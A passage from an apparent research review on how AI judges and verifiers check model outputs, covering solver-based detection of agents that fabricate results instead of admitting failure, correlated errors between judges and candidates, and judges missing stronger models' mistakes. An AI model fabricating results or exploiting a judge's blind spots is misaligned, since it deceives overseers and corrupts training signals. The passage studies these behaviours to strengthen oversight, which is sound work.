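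In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the arrival day. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay that starts on March 15. The solver is given the existence of a flight, the $750 total, the $800 limit and the two dates. It finds that the trip is within budget but the hotel starts a day too early, so it rejects the booking. The verdict doesn't depend on the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one can't change it.

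The researchers tested the system on tasks where agents sometimes fabricate a result, such as a fake file, instead of admitting failure. Four Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, served as both agents and judges in every combination. Each agent size had 200 deceptive and 200 honest records. Ordinary language model judges were 78% to 85% accurate on the smallest agent but only 62% to 71% on the largest. With the solver, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and even the 7B judge was more than 90% accurate on the 72B agent.

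These figures measure agreement with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, whose majority vote the researchers treated as the truth. The panel could have missed some deceptions too. All the agents and judges came from one model family, so the experiment doesn't show how the method works across families.

The contribution of formal logic is also uncertain. In a separate test on the same kind of task, Claude Opus 4.5 was 70% to 80% accurate when it could write Python programs to check the agents' work, compared with 90% to 97% for the full system. But in the trip example, a short Python program with the same facts and rules would reach the same verdict as the solver. Much of the improvement may therefore come from asking the judge narrow factual questions.

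Zhou, Sheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the language model, which can misread the record or turn the request into the wrong rules. Their trip example contains a wrong rule. The user asked for a hotel starting on the arrival day, but the rule only requires check-in to be no earlier than that day. A hotel booked from March 20, after the arrival day, would pass, and the solver cannot detect the mistake.

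### Judging research proposals

It is much harder to write rules for a research proposal, whose value depends on results that nobody has yet obtained. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in response to questions based mostly on real human proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

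The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 77%, based on the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher whose preference counted.

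Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues place both among the leading models on general tests of agents.

The 77% measures agreement, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Opus 4.6 could write many proposals, but neither people nor models could rank them quickly and reliably, so the argument that checking is easier than solving offers little help here.

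Some of the models' errors arose because they often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, though the instructions told them not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%, which is one reason Baig and colleagues expect future models to catch up with people.

Models make much better research decisions when they get scores from experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them choose a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' score while using less than half as much computing power for its experiments. It could use the results of each experiment to choose the next one, whereas a judge in TASTE sees only the text of two proposals.

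## The view that a judge must make different mistakes from the model it judges

Even an easy check fails if the judge makes the same mistake as the candidate model. Suppose a candidate answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Two judges grade it by solving each question themselves and comparing answers. Judge A gets only 50 questions wrong, but on all 50 it gives the same wrong answer as the candidate. Judge B gets 200 wrong, scattered at random, so only 20 are questions the candidate also got wrong. The table assumes B repeats the candidate's answer on all 20.

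| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge gets wrong | 50 | 200 |
| Correct answers accepted | 900 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 80% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 97.3% |

Judge B makes four times as many mistakes as Judge A and rejects 180 correct answers, but it is the better filter. Judge A would accept the same 50 wrong answers however many times it reworked the problems, because its own working leads to those answers.

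Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found some evidence that a second model's difference from the first can matter more than its strength. One model answered a question, and they measured how improbable a second model rated the words of that answer. On MMLU, this measure scored a random wrong answer above a random correct one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. Its performance had no clear relation to how much more accurate the second model was, although a stronger second model did help on open-ended factual questions. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the second model never wrote a reasoned verdict.

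### Measuring similar mistakes

How often two models agree is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes, because more accurate models agree more often anyway. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, are both right on 81% of questions. Two that are each right half the time are both right on only 25%. The first pair agrees far more often, even though the mistakes are independent in both pairs.

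Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. The numerator is the excess agreement, and the denominator is the largest possible excess. CAPA is 0 if the two models agree as much as independent models would, positive if they agree more, and negative if they agree less.

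The observed agreement uses the probability that each model gives to each option:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$D$ is the set of questions, $O(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the two models' probabilities for option $o$. The inner sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

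The expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong, times the chance that they pick the same wrong option if all wrong options are equally attractive.

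If the probabilities aren't available, each model's chosen option gets a probability of 1, so $\bar p$ is the model's accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 240 of 300 four-option questions correctly, or 80%. Their expected agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.653$. If they are both right on 210 questions and both wrong on 30, and give the same wrong answer on 24 of the 30, they agree on 234 questions. Then $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.78$ and CAPA is $(0.78 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653) = 0.37$. The table compares this pair with others of the same accuracy.

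| Pair of models, each 80% accurate | Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong on the same question | 180 | 0 | 0 | 60% | −0.15 |
| Independent | 192 | 12 | 4 | 65.3% | 0 |
| Worked example | 210 | 30 | 24 | 78% | 0.37 |
| Wrong on the same questions, different answers | 240 | 60 | 0 | 80% | 0.42 |
| Wrong on the same questions, same answers | 240 | 60 | 60 | 100% | 1 |

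An older measure, error consistency, is based only on whether each model was right, so it gives the last two pairs the same perfect score. But a judge that compares answers with its own would reject all of the candidate's mistakes in one case and accept them all in the other.

CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. Even two identical models would score 0 if they always split their probability evenly between two options.

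### Similar models get higher scores

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favor models that resemble them, using 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They chose questions that also make sense without the options, and had 39 models answer each one both as multiple choice and in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

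Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The correlation between the score a judge gave a model and the model's CAPA with that judge averaged 0.84.

Some of this correlation comes from accuracy, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and tend to resemble capable judges. The researchers therefore removed the part of both the scores and the similarity that accuracy could predict, then correlated the remainders. This partial correlation ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. Similarity therefore accounted for about 12% to 42% (the squares of these figures) of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained.

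A higher score at the same accuracy means the judge accepted more answers, but the score doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. The study also doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher scores. Goel and colleagues point out that this would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable. None of the judges had training for long reasoning.

### Learning more from a different supervisor

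Similarity also matters when one model is trained on another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four models of 1 to 3 billion, using 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where it was initially less similar to the smaller model. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

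The small supervisors had already trained on the tasks and started out more accurate than the larger models, averaging 79.2% compared with 75.1%. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the larger models' accuracy to 82.5%, and training on the true labels raised it to 86.3%.

To see where the improvement came from, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor got right but the larger model got wrong even after training on the true labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the larger model answered 42.2% of these correctly. They conclude that it had learned information that only the supervisor had, though lucky guesses could explain part of the figure. On questions where the supervisor was wrong and the model trained on true labels was right, the model trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% correctly, so it kept most of its existing ability despite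 the supervisor's mistakes.

### Mistakes grow more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Because of how CAPA is calculated, greater confidence could contribute to the trend, but the researchers found consistent trends with other measures.

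Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

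In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions. Their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies.

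A regression then estimated what predicts matching mistakes. On Hugging Face, two models matched 6.6 percentage points more often if they had the same developer and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. They also matched about 5 points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, that same level of accuracy added 13.5 points, while having the same developer added only 2.2. Picking a judge from another company therefore removes only part of the problem, and the rest appears to grow as models improve.

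### Why weaker models score too high and stronger ones too low

Kim and colleagues next graded models by how often their answers matched the judge's, as Dorner and colleagues had done. The judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

A made-up example shows why. The judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. When it and any given candidate both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

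| | Weaker candidate | Stronger candidate |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Both right | 550 | 770 |
| Only the candidate right | 50 | 130 |
| Only the judge right | 250 | 30 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 90 | 42 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 60 | 28 |
| Score from the judge | 64% | 81.2% |

The judge wrongly gives a candidate a mark when both give the same wrong answer, and wrongly denies it one when the candidate is right and the judge is wrong. The weaker candidate gains 90 marks this way and loses 50, so its score is four points too high. The stronger candidate shares fewer mistakes with the judge and is more often right where the judge is wrong. It gains 42 marks and loses 130, so its score is 8.8 points too low.

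A judge overrates a candidate only if they share mistakes. If the weaker candidate's errors were independent of the judge's and spread evenly over three wrong options, it would gain only about 27 marks, lose 120, and score about 51%. A judge underrates stronger models mainly because of its own limits, but it can still overrate a candidate only slightly better than itself if they share nearly all their mistakes, as in Dorner and colleagues' two-option example.

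### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Two models can both get a question wrong just because it is hard. Suppose two models always get the easy half of a test right, and each independently gets 60% of the hard half right. Each model is 80% accurate overall, but both are wrong on 8% of questions, twice the 4% given by multiplying their overall error rates.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) added question difficulty to the baselines used by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. Most of the excess correlation then shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. Garg also co-wrote the earlier correlated-errors study.

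But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot common to every model looks like a hard question. The correlation between OpenAI's models almost disappeared when the researchers analyzed only those models, and it returned as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so every measurement of excess similarity depends on the analyst's choices.

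A judge that makes the same mistake as the model will accept the wrong answer, whether they share the mistake because the question is hard or because they were trained similarly. The cause matters when choosing a better judge. If the question is hard for every model at that level, a different judge of equal ability won't help much, but a stronger one might.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, adjusted for both difficulty and the appeal of particular wrong options. They studied 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used three as judges. For each candidate, they measured how far a judge's precision fell below its overall precision. This drop had correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 with their two adjusted measures of shared failure, but almost none with ordinary error correlation. The adjusted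 measures also predicted the drop on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems without answer options. However, precision also depends on the candidate's accuracy, and their measure of the drop doesn't correct for this.

When a benchmark's answer key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, both are marked as making the same mistake. Suppose 5% of four-option questions have a wrong key, and the two models make independent mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. If each model gives the right answer 60% of the time, their answers match on 37% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each gives the right answer 90% of the time, the figure is 78%, and their CAPA rises from 0.03 to 0.28. Faulty keys alone can therefore make models' mistakes seem more alike as the models improve.

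Such faults can be common among the questions that strong models appear to fail. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions on which the original grading had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. On three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the model in only four of 152 cases. The others came from flawed questions, wrong reference answers or graders that rejected correct answers. The sample was deliberately full of suspicious cases, so these faults would be much rarer across a whole benchmark.

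When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, that doesn't prove the key is wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a hand check of three suspicious questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The check found independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one of them.

Faulty answer keys also can't easily explain why some pairs of equally capable models share more mistakes than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models wrote replies to open-ended prompts, which have no answer key. They measured how much space a compression program saved when it stored two models' replies together. Pairs whose replies had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested, after controlling for capability and similarity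 of meaning. The effect was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22.

### Beyond multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions limit the possible wrong answers, so models will sometimes choose the same one by chance. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often every model in a small group gave the same wrong answer. This happened on 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, but on none of the 60 problems from two years of AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers.

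The answer options can also hide shared failures, because they let some models guess correctly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave a group of models 79 GPQA questions with and without the options. The number of questions that every model got wrong rose from zero with the options to ten without them. But removing the options also made the questions harder, with average accuracy falling from 66% to 51%, and Chen counted joint failures whether or not the models gave the same wrong answer.

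Different models' errors in numerical estimates are correlated too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between the errors of 15 small models on rough estimation problems, using measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious answer keys changed the models' average errors only slightly. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

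Evidence on recent models is more limited, but it also suggests that their errors are correlated. Chen found an average error correlation of 0.38 on MMLU-Pro across 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 matched GPT-4.1's wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Opus 4.7 did too, but with only 12 shared wrong answers, the result was not statistically significant.

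Reasoning may make a model's remaining errors more repetitive. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same models with and without a chain of thought. With reasoning, the models made fewer errors but repeated a smaller set of wrong answers. These errors come from repeated attempts by the same model, so the finding applies most directly to a model that judges its own work.

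### How much independence is worth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for weighing independence against accuracy. Suppose two models judge the same false claims, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the shares that each wrongly accepts. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$f_1 f_2 + \rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

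The first term is the overlap expected if errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the two models jointly accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent. If the less accurate model shares all of the other's errors, they jointly accept 5%, ten times as many at the same accuracy.

Real models differ much less than that. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

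The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If both models accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. The experiment used fixed claims, and errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges answers that another wrote. But a less accurate judge from another family could easily lose more by making extra mistakes than it gains by making different ones.

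## Whether a stronger model's mistakes escape the same judge

In experiments, judges catch far fewer of a stronger model's mistakes, although a judge that solves each problem itself or applies a mechanical test should usually reject a wrong answer whichever model wrote it.

Zhou and colleagues measured this with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged answers from all 15, including its own. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts.

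The judges came closer to accepting every answer as the candidate model got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. Error detection fell similarly for nearly all the judges in all three subject areas. In most cases, the judges accepted more than 70% of correct answers, and they accepted nearly 100% of those from the strongest candidates.

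The pattern held whether Zhou and colleagues told Qwen2.5 72B to solve each problem before grading or to check the answer step by step. It also held for a larger judge, Qwen3 235B, which they tested only on mathematics.

Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 32B come from the same developer, so similar training may account for part of the fall from 68% to 17%. It can't account for the whole pattern, because GPT-4o also caught fewer mistakes as the candidates improved.

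### Comparing mistakes on the same problems

Weak models get many easy problems wrong, while strong models fail mainly on hard ones. Comparing all their mistakes would therefore mix the effect of the model with the effect of the problem's difficulty. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues measured error detection only on problems that every candidate model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. They drew one wrong answer per candidate for each problem and repeated the draw eight times. They measured acceptance of correct answers on problems that every candidate had solved at least once.

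This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the 68% leaves out Llama 3.1 8B's mistakes on problems that the best candidates always solved.

The selection may also favor problems with faulty answer keys. If a strong candidate answers such a problem correctly and the judge accepts the answer, the judge appears to have missed an error. Zhou and colleagues rechecked rejected mathematics answers with other programs and two language models. This can identify correct answers that were rejected for their unusual format, but not those that were rejected because the key was wrong.

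Faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain most of the fall, however. Suppose 20 of every 100 Qwen3 32B answers that the key marked wrong were really correct, and the judge accepted 19 of them. It would then have caught 16 of the 80 real mistakes, or 20%. For its true error detection rate to reach 68%, about 81 of the 100 answers would have to be correct.

### Obvious slips and consistent errors

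Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kinds of mistakes that models make. One problem asks for the probability that the sum is even when two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime. This covers 26 of the 36 combinations, so the answer is 13/18.

Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly but added the odd sums to the even ones and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5 72B identified the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but reasoned correctly from there and got 25/36. Qwen repeated GPT-4o's claim that both numbers must be odd, checked the remaining arithmetic and accepted the answer.

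The judge's verdict on Llama's answer shows that it could solve this problem, but it didn't use that ability when it read a tidy argument. This counts against the view that a judge fails only on problems it can't solve. It also shows how a judge can share a candidate's mistake without having made it independently.

To see whether the example was typical, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for obvious errors: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These errors were less common in answers from more capable candidate models. But GPT-4.1-mini may have missed some of the stronger models' obvious errors for the same reasons the other judges did. A more direct test would compare how often judges catch wrong answers from a single candidate model when those answers contain obvious errors and when they don't.

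A judge can accept an answer that contains an obvious mistake. In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a weak judge accepted a short, fluent answer that calculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550.

### Hard problems and the judge's own solution

Problem difficulty affected the judges differently than candidate strength did. Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it. Judges accepted more correct answers as problems became easier, but their error detection showed no clear trend.

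On hard problems, a judge's own solution is more often wrong, so the judge rejects more correct answers. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Two of the six balls Bob can choose from would make the bags identical again, so the probability that they end up identical is 1/3. GPT-4o, as the judge, correctly counted two balls out of six but still gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected a correct answer.

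GPT-4.1-mini labeled 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems as containing a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. Faulty solutions are therefore a major cause of these rejections, but the labels leave more than half unexplained. A faulty solution is less likely to make a judge accept a wrong answer, because the judge's own wrong answer would usually have to match the one it is grading. This may be why difficulty affects the rate of wrongful rejections more than the rate of wrongful acceptances.

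Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B as judges in their long-reasoning mode. Unlike the ordinary judges, these caught more errors on easier problems. They still caught fewer errors from stronger candidates, although their error detection fell from high to middling rather than to low.

### When a more capable judge helps

Across all problems, judges that solved more of them also judged better. This relationship changed when the researchers separated the problems by difficulty, as these approximate figures for mathematics show.

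| Share of attempts solved by the 15 models | Judges compared | Judges' solving accuracy | Judges' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 32B | 40% and 60% | 70% for both |
| 40–50% (medium) | A weaker model and Qwen3 32B | 50% and 80% | 70% and 75% |
| 90–100% (easy) | Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B | Nearly 100% for both | About 10 points apart |

On medium problems, solving accuracy and balanced accuracy rose together, with a correlation above 0.9. But balanced accuracy rose much less, by only five points for a 30-point rise in solving accuracy in the example.

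On hard problems, more capable judges graded hardly better than less capable ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judging such problems requires more problem-solving ability than any of their models had. On easy problems, nearly every capable judge could find the solution, so differences between judges had to come from other skills, such as noticing a subtle mistake in another model's argument.

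"Hard" here means hard for these 15 models. A newer judge might solve nearly all of these problems, so the plateau doesn't show that extra ability stops helping at a fixed level of difficulty.

### More missed errors but fewer wrong answers

A judge can miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors and still accept fewer wrong answers from it than from a weaker model. Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers, with the weaker one right 50% of the time and the stronger one 90%. The judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both. It catches 68% of the weaker model's errors and 17% of the stronger model's, which are the detection rates of Qwen2.5 72B.

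| | Weaker candidate | Stronger candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 475 of 500 | 855 of 900 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 340 of 500 | 17 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 160 | 83 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81.5% | 56% |
| Precision | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| Verifier gain (points) | 24.8 | 1.2 |
| Rejected answers that were really wrong | 340 of 365 (93%) | 17 of 62 (27%) |

Out of every hundred answers, the judge accepts 16 wrong ones from the weaker candidate and about eight from the stronger one. The stronger candidate's number is lower because it makes far fewer mistakes. If it were right only 80% of the time, 166 of its 1,000 answers would be wrong and accepted, slightly more than for the weaker candidate.

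The stronger candidate is the better choice for someone who will simply use the accepted answers, because its precision is higher. But the judge raises that precision by only about one point, and 45 of the 62 answers it rejected were correct.

The error detection rate matters more when a single mistake could do serious harm, for example in code that controls a power plant. The operator needs to know whether the judge will catch a mistake, and this judge would miss about five out of six mistakes.

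When the verdicts serve as rewards, training depends on how much more often the judge accepts correct answers than wrong ones. In the example, that difference shrinks from 63 points for the weaker candidate to 12 for the stronger one, which is one way a capability gap can weaken training. In a ranking, the stronger candidate's true lead of 40 points would look like 30, because the judge accepts 63.5% of the weaker candidate's answers and 93.8% of the stronger one's. This judge overrates both candidates because it is lenient, whereas a judge that only compares answers with its own tends to underrate stronger models.

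If the judge's error rates on the weaker candidate also held for the stronger one, it would accept only 32 of the stronger candidate's 100 wrong answers, and its precision would be 96.4%. It actually accepts 83, and its precision is 91.2%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore argues for measuring false acceptance on the candidate model's own mistakes, not on artificial errors or those of other models.

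Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers helped most when the candidate model was fairly weak. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. Across whole subject areas, filtering more often closed 30% to 50% of the gap between two models. With a strong candidate, the gain in mathematics was at most about 10 points, whether the judge was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B.

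### Judges trained on older models' answers

Many developers train a small model to judge answers, and its training data can only contain answers from models that already exist. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges grade answers from newer models. The older models included Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the newer ones included Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B. On DeepScaleR, a collection of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the older models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the newer ones 42% to 50%.

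The judges compared two answers from the same model, one correct and one wrong. As in *JudgeBench*, they got credit only if they picked the correct answer whichever one was shown first. The older and newer test sets used the same questions, and no judge was trained or tested on answers from the model it was built from.

The researchers used explanations written by GPT-4o to train three models as judges, each with three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the judge to imitate explanations that led to correct verdicts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to prefer those explanations to ones that led to wrong verdicts. The third method combines the two. The table shows the DPO results on DeepScaleR questions that the judges had not seen in training. Each cell gives accuracy on older models' answers, then on newer models' answers.

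| Judge's training | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% / 27.8% | 33.8% / 29.1% | 40.8% / 38.0% |
| Older answers | 39.4% / 33.9% | 56.4% / 54.9% | 68.6% / 65.4% |
| Older answers, then newer ones | 40.1% / 37.2% | 55.3% / 54.8% | 66.8% / 66.1% |
| Newer answers only | 39.6% / 40.9% | 57.2% / 59.2% | 66.3% / 69.7% |

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The untrained models also did worse, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, and both groups lost about 3.5 points on average, so outdated training is probably not the main reason. The newer models' answers seem to have been harder to judge regardless of training, as Zhou and colleagues' results would suggest.

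Training on newer answers nevertheless removed this disadvantage. It raised accuracy on newer answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and eight of the nine judges trained this way did better on newer answers than on older ones. Even 8-billion-parameter judges could therefore learn to recognize many of the mistakes they had missed. Each wrong answer appeared beside a correct one, however, which made the mistakes easier to recognize. The training also required problems with known answers, which a developer may not have for a model whose work is too hard for people to check.

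Retraining judges from scratch for each new generation of models is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also continued training the DPO judges from older answers on newer ones. On newer answers, this improved the judges by only 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, and the judges trained from scratch were still 3.7, 4.3 and 3.6 points ahead. These scores don't support their conclusion that continued training largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch. However, the continued training was shorter, with one pass through the newer data instead of three.

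On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, judges trained on older answers lost at most 1.8 points on newer ones. New questions often lowered scores more than new models did. On DeepScaleR, most judges scored 2 to 10 points lower on questions they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions.

### Evidence from 2026 models

The candidate models in the shelf-life study came out between June 2024 and March 2025. The newest in Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, the Qwen3 models, came out in spring 2025. All are far less capable than current models. Studies of 2026 models address parts of the question, but none repeats the full comparison on problems with known answers.

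*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's own ability still matters on hard problems. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled 888 model-written proofs, and 11 models judged them. For 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, each judge also wrote its own proofs. The table shows six of the judges. A verdict counts only if the judge's reasons also agreed with the experts' analysis.

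| Judge | Score for its own proofs | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 62.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 96.5% | 47.2% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7% | 68.5% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 99.5% | 41.4% | 70.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% | 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.7% | 95.9% | 32.5% | 64.2% |

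Among the 11 judges, those that wrote better proofs generally caught more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but also tended to accept fewer valid ones (correlation −0.49). These trends largely cancel out in balanced accuracy, which averages the two rates. A plateau in balanced accuracy, like the one Zhou and colleagues found on hard problems, can therefore hide an improvement in error detection.

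The lower acceptance rate was partly due to GPT-5.5's strictness. Of the 95 valid proofs it rejected in the full set, it was too strict on 94, for example by objecting to a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation. The rates also come from unusually difficult cases, because the researchers selected proofs on which a smaller judge kept changing its verdict. They didn't report results separately for each model that wrote the proofs, so the study doesn't show which model's mistakes were hardest to catch.

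*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared stronger and weaker candidates directly, but on a small scale. It examined wrong programs that pass a programming benchmark's original tests (about three per task) but fail a much larger set. Two leading models were poor at recognizing such errors in their own programs. Even the best judge tested was far worse at recognizing the leading models' errors than a weaker model's. This matches the earlier pattern, but the programs came from different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect task difficulty. Zhang warns against generalizing from two models on one benchmark.

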